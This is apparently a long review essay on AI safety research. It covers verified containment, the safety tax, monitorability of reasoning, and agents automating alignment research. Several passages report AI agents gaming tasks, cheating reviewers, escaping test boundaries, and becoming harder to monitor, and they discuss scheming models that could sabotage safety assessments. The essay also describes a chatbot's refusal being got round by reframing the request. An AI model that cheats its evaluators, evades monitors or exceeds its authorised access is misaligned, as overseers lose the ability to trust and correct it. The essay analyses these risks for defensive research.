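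Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme develops tools for auditing them. A long list of assumptions may be much easier for people to examine than a network with billions of parameters. In fields where causes are uncertain, such as epidemiology and economics, she suggests that people may have to check models for consistency rather than correctness. Such a check could show that a forecast contradicts its own assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

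### Specifying parts of alignment research

Alignment research as a whole doesn't meet Dalrymple's conditions. Researchers disagree about its basic concepts, and they can't yet measure much of what they care about. But some parts of an alignment project can be stated precisely enough for a program to check.

| Part of the work | What people could specify | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
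| Containing an experiment | The AI can send data only through approved channels | Whether the hardware and the people with access are secure |
| Running an experiment | The job stays within its budget of time and computing power | Whether the experiment is worth running |
| Programming | The code calculates the intended test score for every input | Whether the score measures alignment |
| Analysing a small network | Its output stays within a safe range for every input in a defined set | Whether large networks behave the same way |
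| Developing theory | The theorem follows from its assumptions | Whether real AI systems satisfy the assumptions |

Containment is closest to practical use. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating ARIA's tools was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure (ARIA's interview). A similar firewall around OpenAI's cybersecurity test might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face if its specification had covered the route they took.

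Verified programming could also help with training. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder to game than ordinary tests, because a program has to be correct in every case. An agent could not have gamed the MONA coding task with trivial tests if someone else had specified the problem and the agent had needed to provide a proof that passed a checker.

This approach cannot yet address the central questions of alignment, such as whether a model is honest, because no one has stated them formally. There is also no world model that predicts how a large network will behave in situations unlike its training.

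Drexler's services could take on more of this work, because a bounded task does not need a formal definition of success. A developer could give an AI two days and a fixed amount of computing power to look for mistakes in a proposed theory of honesty. Software could enforce those limits, and a proof could show that the software works, but people would have to judge the answer. The AI might withhold the most serious mistake it found, and neither the time limit nor the proof would reveal that.

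## Safety and capability in trained language models

Companies usually build their leading systems by training a general language model, training it further to refuse harmful requests and behave well, and using monitors to watch what it does, rather than by following any of the designs described so far. If this further training always reduced capability, every developer would face a trade-off, however good its methods, but if the loss depends on the method, better training could move the frontier.

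### Safety and capability as directions

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. For example, moving the point in one direction makes a model more likely to refuse a request. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Robin Young assumes that safety and each capability have such directions, and that the angle between the safety direction and a capability's direction determines how much safety training reduces that capability.

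If α is the angle between the safety direction and one capability direction, then

tax rate = cos² α

The rate is the squared projection of the safety direction on the capability direction. When the two are at 90°, the rate is 0, so a developer can make the model safer without affecting the capability. At 60° the cosine is one half, so the rate is 25%. At 0° the rate is 100%, and any change in one is an equal change in the other.

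Suppose training can move the model's representations by at most a distance B, a limit that developers usually impose through a KL penalty. If they keep the capability exactly where it was, they can still gain B√(1 − tax rate) in safety. At a tax rate of 25%, which corresponds to an angle of 60°, that is about 87% of what they could gain by ignoring the capability. A 25% rate therefore does not mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability.

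Squaring also removes the sign, which a developer would need in order to know whether a step towards safety raises or lowers capability. At 60° the step raises capability and at 120° it lowers it by the same amount, but both angles give a rate of 25%. Young describes 0° as the case where any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, although the paper's equation has the two rising together. Elsewhere the paper allows for a "negative tax", where an improvement in capability helps safety.

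Young expects directions to overlap for two reasons. First, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features can't all be at right angles. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so this overlap shrinks as models grow. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 100 unrelated capabilities would produce a total rate of about 2.4%. Second, some tasks use the same skills. Persuasion and manipulation both require an understanding of what will influence a reader, and a bigger model would not separate them. Young therefore predicts that the tax on arithmetic and translation will shrink with size, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry will level off.

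Nobody appears to have tested these predictions. Other researchers have found good evidence of directions for simple yes-or-no matters such as refusal, but finer judgements may be more complicated. Young shows that the theory fits several earlier experiments but does not count this as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable amount of overlap would fit them too. The theory also covers only small changes to a model and its average behaviour, not its response to the worst input an attacker can find. It also assumes that researchers have identified the safety direction correctly. If they have instead found the direction for sounding cautious, they could move a model a long way along it with little loss of capability but without making it much safer.

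### Advice that an attacker can read

The theorem by Mattsson and colleagues about public advice doesn't depend on how a model works inside. It concerns a defender and an attacker in a game where whatever one gains, the other loses. Both know the rules, but neither may have enough computing power to find the best strategy. An AI that can find it gives advice. The theorem shows that these three conditions can't all hold:

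1. *Maximal helpfulness.* In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
2. *Less than maximal harm.* In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his best strategy.
3. *No situational awareness.* The AI can't tell who is asking, so both players can get the same advice.

The proof relies on the fact that, in almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier than starting from nothing. An attacker who can solve the equations, and can do anything else the defender can do, can therefore turn her advice into his own best strategy. Any two of the conditions can hold together if he couldn't have found that strategy unaided. For example, an AI that says nothing satisfies the second and third.

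Mattsson and colleagues also give an example about information rather than computing power. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets ½. Without advice, the defender expects ½. If the AI tells only her where the treasure is, she always goes to the right place. Half the time the attacker goes there too, so she expects ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If the AI tells both players, they both go to the right place and she gets ½.

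Chatbots face a similar problem. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. But when the user claimed to be the likely target and asked what to watch for, it described several patterns, with examples that a bully could also use.

The theorem rules out perfect help, but a compromise may still be very good. Another example has four equally likely situations. The defender's choice decides the result in two of them, and the attacker's choice decides it in the other two. If the AI always announces the situation, each player wins half the time. If it announces the situation only when the defender's choice matters, she wins in both of those situations and, because the attacker learns nothing he can use, half the time in the other two. This raises her expected payoff from ½ to ¾.

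An AI designed to help a defender can leave her worse off. Suppose that in a non-zero-sum game she is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without the AI, his best choice is a minor attack, and her payoff is 2. With the AI, whenever she is strong, it announces this, because doing so deters him and raises her payoff to 3. When she is weak, the AI's silence reveals it, so he launches a major attack and her payoff is −10. Her average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5. She would do better with an AI that had committed in advance to saying nothing.

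The most promising option is to give up the third condition. Companies already restrict some of their strongest models to approved users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. An AI could also ask questions that a real defender could easily answer, or encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. Attackers will respond by imitating defenders, so this approach works only to the extent that imitation is difficult or expensive. Developers could instead have the AI give deliberately imperfect advice, but Mattsson and colleagues expect competition to discourage that.

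The theorem matters most for products that anyone can use. When a laboratory runs an AI privately for its own alignment research, attackers can't read the answers unless someone steals them.

### Reasoning lost to safety training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affected models that reason at length before answering. They trained three such models, each with 32 billion parameters and all built from the same original model, on 1,000 examples of refusing a harmful question. One version of the training data showed long reasoning before each refusal, while the other showed a short fixed thought and then an immediate refusal.

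The researchers then asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions, and a separate program judged the answers. The table shows the results for the model s1.1-32B. Accuracy is the average over three tests of mathematics and science.

| Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
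| After reasoning training and short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

None of these four versions dominates another. Reasoning training made the model much more accurate but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training.

The tax varied widely between the other two models. On the science test alone, training on the long refusals reduced a DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled what this model would have written. With a model called LIMO, the same training reduced accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4% and slightly increased harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the untrained version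 dominated the trained one.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they used only safety examples in the second stage. A model trained on 1,000 short refusals and no mathematics may learn to reason less on every task.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results that a program can verify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such methods helped but left a slight loss.

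The disagreement is partly about how to define the safety tax. The survey defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which makes the trade-off true by definition. *SAVeR²* defines it as whatever reasoning performance a model loses, so the tax is zero if the model loses none, and experiments can test whether there is a trade-off.

### Changing the text a model learns from

Developers can also start earlier, before a model has learned to behave like an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of millions of added, invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

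They then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as gaining resources or avoiding being shut down. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. The documents covered similar situations, so the researchers also tested the models on questions for which they had written no documents. On those, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rates less, to 31% on the first set and 22% on the second.

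The difference persisted after both models went through the same chatbot training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the other model.

The extra documents reduced the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to 45%. When Tice and colleagues added documents only near the end of training, the average was 47%, and most of the improvement in alignment remained. The losses varied by test. On one set of easy science questions, scores fell from 85% to 74% for the model that saw the documents throughout training, but only to 83% for the models that saw them late. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, too much for the researchers to repeat, so chance may explain some of these differences.

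This is a large improvement for a small loss of capability, but the test was simple. The models only chose between two written options, and they were too weak to carry out the long tasks in which misalignment would do the most damage.

### Removing the part of training that does damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tried to protect a model's abilities during safety training. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. Their method uses a few hundred general examples to estimate which adjustments would affect helpfulness and truthfulness, then removes those adjustments from each safety step. The method is an attempt to create Young's 90° case, although it works with the model's parameters rather than its representations of text.

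The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, after two stages of safety training. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary safety training | With the damaging part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Safety in conversations (WildChat) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 89.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 |
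| Following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Short factual questions | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The method recovered more than half of the lost ability to follow instructions but reversed some of the gains in refusing harmful requests and in conversational safety. On these figures, it changed Llama's balance between safety and capability without clearly improving it.

Sun and colleagues average the percentage gains over the original model across ten tests. The average gain is 19.7% with ordinary training and 33.0% with their method. Because these are percentage changes, an improvement from 1.9 to 3.3 on short factual questions counts as a 73% gain. Without that test, the average would be about 31% for ordinary training and 29% for the new method. The researchers advise readers to look at the individual scores.

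The method did better with another model, Qwen2.5 7B, and a single stage of training on preferences. All four safety scores were higher than with ordinary training, and none of the other six scores fell by more than 0.7 points. This comes close to dominance and suggests that ordinary safety training can reduce ability more than necessary. However, the method takes more computing time. In one comparison, training took 2 hours 56 minutes rather than 1 hour 49 minutes.

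### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers also rely on monitors, which can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Shah and colleagues also warn that this opportunity may not last.

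In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed two measures to help developers notice if a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They had a language model rate reasoning on both measures, and several leading models scored highly in October 2025. They warned that these measures do not show whether monitoring would work against a model trying to evade it.

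Eleven months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's technical documentation, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease". OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It considers readable reasoning a core research goal, but concluded that developers also need ways to audit a model without relying on its reasoning.

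Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a more efficient design that leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the original news report had caused undue alarm, and said that the company had limited its use of the technique. OpenAI's overview does not attribute the decrease to the design. If a design like this does make reasoning harder to read, a developer who wants readable reasoning has to give up some efficiency. The readable model could still do the same work, but it would need more computing power.

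Running the monitors also takes compute. OpenAI monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, such as a web browser, and says this has a "significant compute cost". It gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much compute the monitoring adds.

Astra improved on other measures of safety. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors relied on reading the model's reasoning, some of the improvement could come from weaker monitoring.

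Even if a newer model really does behave better than an older one, it may be less safe, because monitors may miss more of its sabotage. Suppose, hypothetically, that the older model attempts serious sabotage in 2% of projects and monitors miss 10% of the attempts, while the newer model attempts it in 1% of projects and monitors miss 30%. The share of projects with undetected sabotage then rises from 0.2% to 0.3%.

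### When a safety score measures capability

Some research finds that more capable models are also safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three that best resisted attempts to get harmful answers were all reasoning models. This is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety. But the models came from different companies with different training methods, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on safety. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training alone more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

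A rising safety score can also be misleading if the test partly measures capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by being more honest, judging its own uncertainty better, or knowing more. If it only knows more, it will score higher on a truthfulness test without being any less inclined to deceive people.

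Suppose that, among existing models, every extra 10 points on a reasoning test comes with about 8 extra points on a safety test. A new training method raises a model's reasoning score from 60 to 70 and its safety score from 50 to 58. The new model dominates the old one because it scores higher on both tests. But any other way of adding 10 points of reasoning would have produced the same safety score. A method that raised the safety score to 58 and left reasoning at 60 would be much better evidence of progress on safety.

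Hendrycks and Mazeika call this relationship the safety-capabilities balance, and they want researchers to report how each new method affects both safety and capabilities. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a program recognises inputs unlike anything it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve it without increasing accuracy.

*Safetywashing* (2024) analysed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many of them correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The alignment pretraining results don't have this problem, because the models chose better actions while their capability scores fell slightly.

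A loss of capability can also make a model look safer. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word beginning with F, and it found one. After training on long refusals, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong. A model that fails this way on a dangerous question is less useful to an attacker, but it hasn't learned to refuse.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities. Some people object that certain safety problems can't be studied without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can work on the many other problems that need attention while the rest of the field produces better models, as it will anyway. Their advice need not conflict with Google DeepMind's advice to improve the performance of safe designs. For example, fixing a filter so that it stops blocking harmless chemistry questions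 lets people get more work done with the same model.

### From refusal rates to catastrophic risk

A refusal test can cover a wide range of requests. Huang and colleagues count a request for a swear word as a harmful question, but a model that answers more questions like this one is not noticeably more likely to cause a catastrophe. A refusal rate is informative about catastrophic misuse only if the questions are about things like biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

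Even then, the rate has to be extremely high. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines:

nines = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of success, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. By this measure, the short refusals took s1.1-32B from 0.2 nines to 2.1. At 2.1 nines, each attempt has a 0.8% chance of getting a harmful answer, so 100 independent attempts have a 55% chance of getting at least one. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions would establish only about 2.5 nines. In many industries, a product can eventually be reliable enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such point exists when the risk is a permanent catastrophe, because each extra nine makes civilisation's expected lifetime ten times as long.

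Attackers also choose their questions carefully. One of the Qwen models that Sun and colleagues trained scored 87 out of 100 on a test of refusing harmful requests. When the researchers searched automatically for wording that would get past its training, the attack succeeded 26% of the time.

The danger from each answer depends on the model's capability. Suppose safety training cuts the share of dangerous requests that a model answers from 8% to 0.8%, but the model is also more capable than the last one, so each answer is ten times as likely to lead to a catastrophe. The risk from misuse is then the same as before, even though the refusal rate has risen from 92% to 99.2%.

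Refusal tests are even less informative about an AI that pursues its own goals. It could refuse every harmful request and still pursue its plans, since they don't depend on anyone making such a request. The situations that Tice and colleagues invented are more relevant because they involve power and shutdown, but a model hiding its goals would have good reason to pick the aligned answer. Their models were probably too weak for this kind of deception. With a much stronger model, a low rate of misaligned answers could mean either that the training had worked or that the model had recognised the test.

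## AI agents that do alignment research

AI companies also plan to use their strongest models as alignment researchers. The agents read papers, write code, run experiments and report their findings, while people choose the goals and decide how to use the results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) explains that safety research will need automation to keep pace as AI takes over more of AI development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which it says could also work on alignment.

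This design puts no fixed limit on what the AI can think about. To do alignment research, the AI has to understand how developers train models, how a model might deceive its developers, and how they might catch it. This helps explain why Yudkowsky ranks solving alignment among the most dangerous tasks.

### One model helps to align the next

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical version of the plan, which involves a series of agents, each more capable than the last. The researchers are sceptical of the plan.

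1. Developers build Agent 0, which can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that it is not scheming.
2. People and many copies of Agent 0 study how to align Agent 1.
3. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the assessment is good enough, the developers put Agent 1 to work, and it helps to align and assess Agent 2.

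Each generation of agents does more of the work. At first the agents improve test scores, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the research directions and write the assessments. Later the agents propose new lines of research and draft the assessments themselves, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. The plan assumes that each step is small enough for Agent N to work out how to align its successor, Agent N+1.

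Small risks can add up over such a series. If each assessment had a 2% chance of wrongly passing a scheming successor, the chance of at least one mistake in ten steps would be about 18%. A scheming agent would then help assess its own successor.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that automating alignment research is a better plan than expecting people to align a superintelligence by themselves. He focuses on an "alignment MVP", an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. (MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that works.) An aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder. With an MVP's help, people could align a superintelligence faster if they were able to do it alone, and might succeed even if they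 weren't.

Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to take control from people would be capable of alignment research at this level. Developers will therefore probably have such an AI for at least a while before they could lose control. The main question is whether they can safely get it to do this research. His argument does not rule out that an alignment MVP is also too hard to build. He acknowledges that someone could think building one is nearly as hard as aligning a superintelligence, although he doubts this.

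### Fixing ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence that agents can already help. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. The behaviours included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

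Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After an AI monitor approved its code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

A separate program scored each method on between three and five public tests, using this formula:

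share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents didn't know about. The researchers then applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and those models improved too. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke it. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, so they depended on people to choose several good tests.

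Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea improved the scores without failing the capability check.

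Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which exaggerates that method's quality. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The researchers conclude only that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, on a scale that people can't match. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

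In another experiment, closer to the plan, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score to 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

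The result shows that a model can improve the measured behaviour of one slightly more capable than itself, which the plan requires at every step. It doesn't show that Sonnet did nine-tenths of Anthropic's alignment work in three days. The early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was trying to raise the score on this kind of audit, whereas Anthropic's training has to prepare the model for everything its users might do with it.

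### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when they have no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them, a subject close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running Claude, chips for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

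The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem they hit, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in error loops. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, dropped them after small tests, and presented weak negative results as real findings. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore approaches but settled on one after five hours. Both left more than half of their credit unspent.

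The agents also made poor use of criticism. In about fifteen rounds of revision, a separate AI reviewer never recommended accepting their drafts. It raised many of the same problems as the human authors, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to change the research. This suggests that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

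Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same failings. They have not yet published results for the stronger models released since.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company's own figures, its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August, but very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

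Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This counts brief corrections and major rescues alike, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the tasks would have failed without help. Still, it suggests that developers can't yet expect an agent to complete a day's research without help.

### Experiments and arguments

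According to Carlsmith, automating alignment research safely depends on the AI's motives and on people's ability to evaluate its work. If people can tell good research from bad, they can keep adjusting the AI until its research is good. Otherwise, the AI may learn to flatter their opinions or cheat on their tests, and they may not notice. Safe automation also takes enough time, money and computing power, which he thinks developers could easily fail to provide.

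People can evaluate a piece of work itself or the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can check the equations or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most judgements mix the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but the detective is assuming that the suspect couldn't invent such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

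How well people can evaluate the work itself depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | They see whether the number went up | Making a model less sycophantic on a test |
| Normal science | They check it against experiments or mathematics | Finding out whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
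| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe |

Carlsmith expects people to evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. They might do better, since experiments on AI models are quick and researchers can look inside the models. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people in fields like philosophy and futurism rarely settle their disagreements, even after a very long time. The distinction depends on how people check a result, so relativity counts as normal science here even though it was an enormous conceptual advance, because it made predictions that physicists could test.

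Chen's agents improved measured scores. The agents in the other study attempted something closer to normal science and failed, and neither study tested conceptual research. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical and conceptual research from direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned. He argues that the types differ in how much damage a subtly misaligned AI could do. Sonnet's work on Opus 4.8 was direct alignment work. A mistake in a research paper can mislead readers, but they have a chance to notice it before acting on it, whereas a flaw in training data can go straight into the next model.

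Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways to judge conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent string theory discoveries out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce the discoveries with the model's help, perhaps by listening to two copies of it debate. If the physicists reliably reached the right answers, the method would let people judge work beyond their expertise. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test, but he assumes building a safe superintelligence will.

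### Errors that look convincing

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent ever schemes. Nobody can safely test for a catastrophe directly, so researchers have to judge how much they can learn from substitutes such as honesty tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* likewise accepts that no company can test a model in every situation. Experts can be wrong for decades, as physicists were about the aether that was supposed to carry light. Experiments eventually exposed that mistake, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error.

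Human researchers make these errors too, but the sceptics expect an AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

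Agents with the same training are also likely to have the same blind spots. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, although they were free to choose others. This did no harm when a test could show whether the technique worked. It would matter more if the agents all interpreted ambiguous evidence the same way.

Shared assumptions can make a safety assessment badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new model seems equally likely to be scheming or not. It then passes ten tests, each of which an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption that would let any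 model pass, the chance of scheming is about 9%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it.

Carlsmith has several replies to worries like these. Many industries want AI to do work that is hard to evaluate, such as devising a business strategy, so companies have a financial reason to solve the problem. An alignment MVP also only has to match top human researchers, whose work other people can already evaluate. And people often predict behaviour that they can't safely test, as when they are confident that someone they know well wouldn't stab them if handed a knife.

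The first reply is weaker than it looks. An online commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that people can ultimately judge more capable AI by the money it earns, but can judge alignment only by their own fallible opinions. Carlsmith concedes that a developer can recover from a failed training run but perhaps not from a failed safety assessment. He also admits that people trust their colleagues' work partly because they know those colleagues are trying to do it well, which they may not know about an AI.

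An AI may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use. OpenAI has found some evidence that tests remain useful despite this. Models that did better on one of its tests also tended to do better in real use. Surprisingly, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. But models have few opportunities to cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, so these findings are weak evidence of how they would behave if they had one.

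The sceptics' argument is stronger against the overall assessment than against single experiments, which other researchers can repeat. Bowkis and colleagues want research on breaking hard judgements into easier ones and on predicting when an AI's good performance will carry over to tasks that nobody can check. They don't conclude that the plan is hopeless, but they note that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

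### Cheating and sabotage

A scheming AI would make all this harder. It could design errors to survive the particular checks its developers use, or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways to do safe alignment research despite this possibility.

- *The AI may not scheme in the first place.* Alignment research aims at a distant goal, but each agent could work on short tasks, with people approving it step by step, and might not need long-term goals of its own.
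- *Developers may be able to detect scheming and train it away.* They could use weaker AI to help.
- *Developers may get good work from a scheming AI anyway.* They would have to check everything it produced, stop it from holding back, and block its other opportunities to do harm.

Carlsmith finds the third option frightening and would accept it only long enough to learn how to rule out scheming. It would also suit experiments better than conceptual work, because people can check experiments without trusting whoever ran them. Some people think any AI capable of serious science will scheme by default, which would rule out the first option. Carlsmith replies that this is a strong prediction about how little science non-scheming AIs will be able to do.

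The cheating that researchers have caught so far has been fairly unambitious. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to read the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping random variation would raise its score. In others, agents disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer or wrote training data that imitated the tests. None of the cheating affected the methods that the researchers reported. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

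These figures include only the cheating that somebody caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it. Christiano (2026), who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, he says, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed remedies. Such a model could be a bad alignment researcher without any long-term plan, just by favouring results that look good over results that are true.

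Agents from OpenAI and from Anthropic reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Developers therefore have to contain their research agents as well as check the agents' work.

### A separate model for alignment research

An AI that studies alignment may need knowledge of human psychology, game theory and computer security. Carlsmith accepts that this makes it more dangerous than an AI for a narrower science. But the leading models have already learned about these subjects from the internet, and he thinks the extra risk of having them work on alignment is worth taking.

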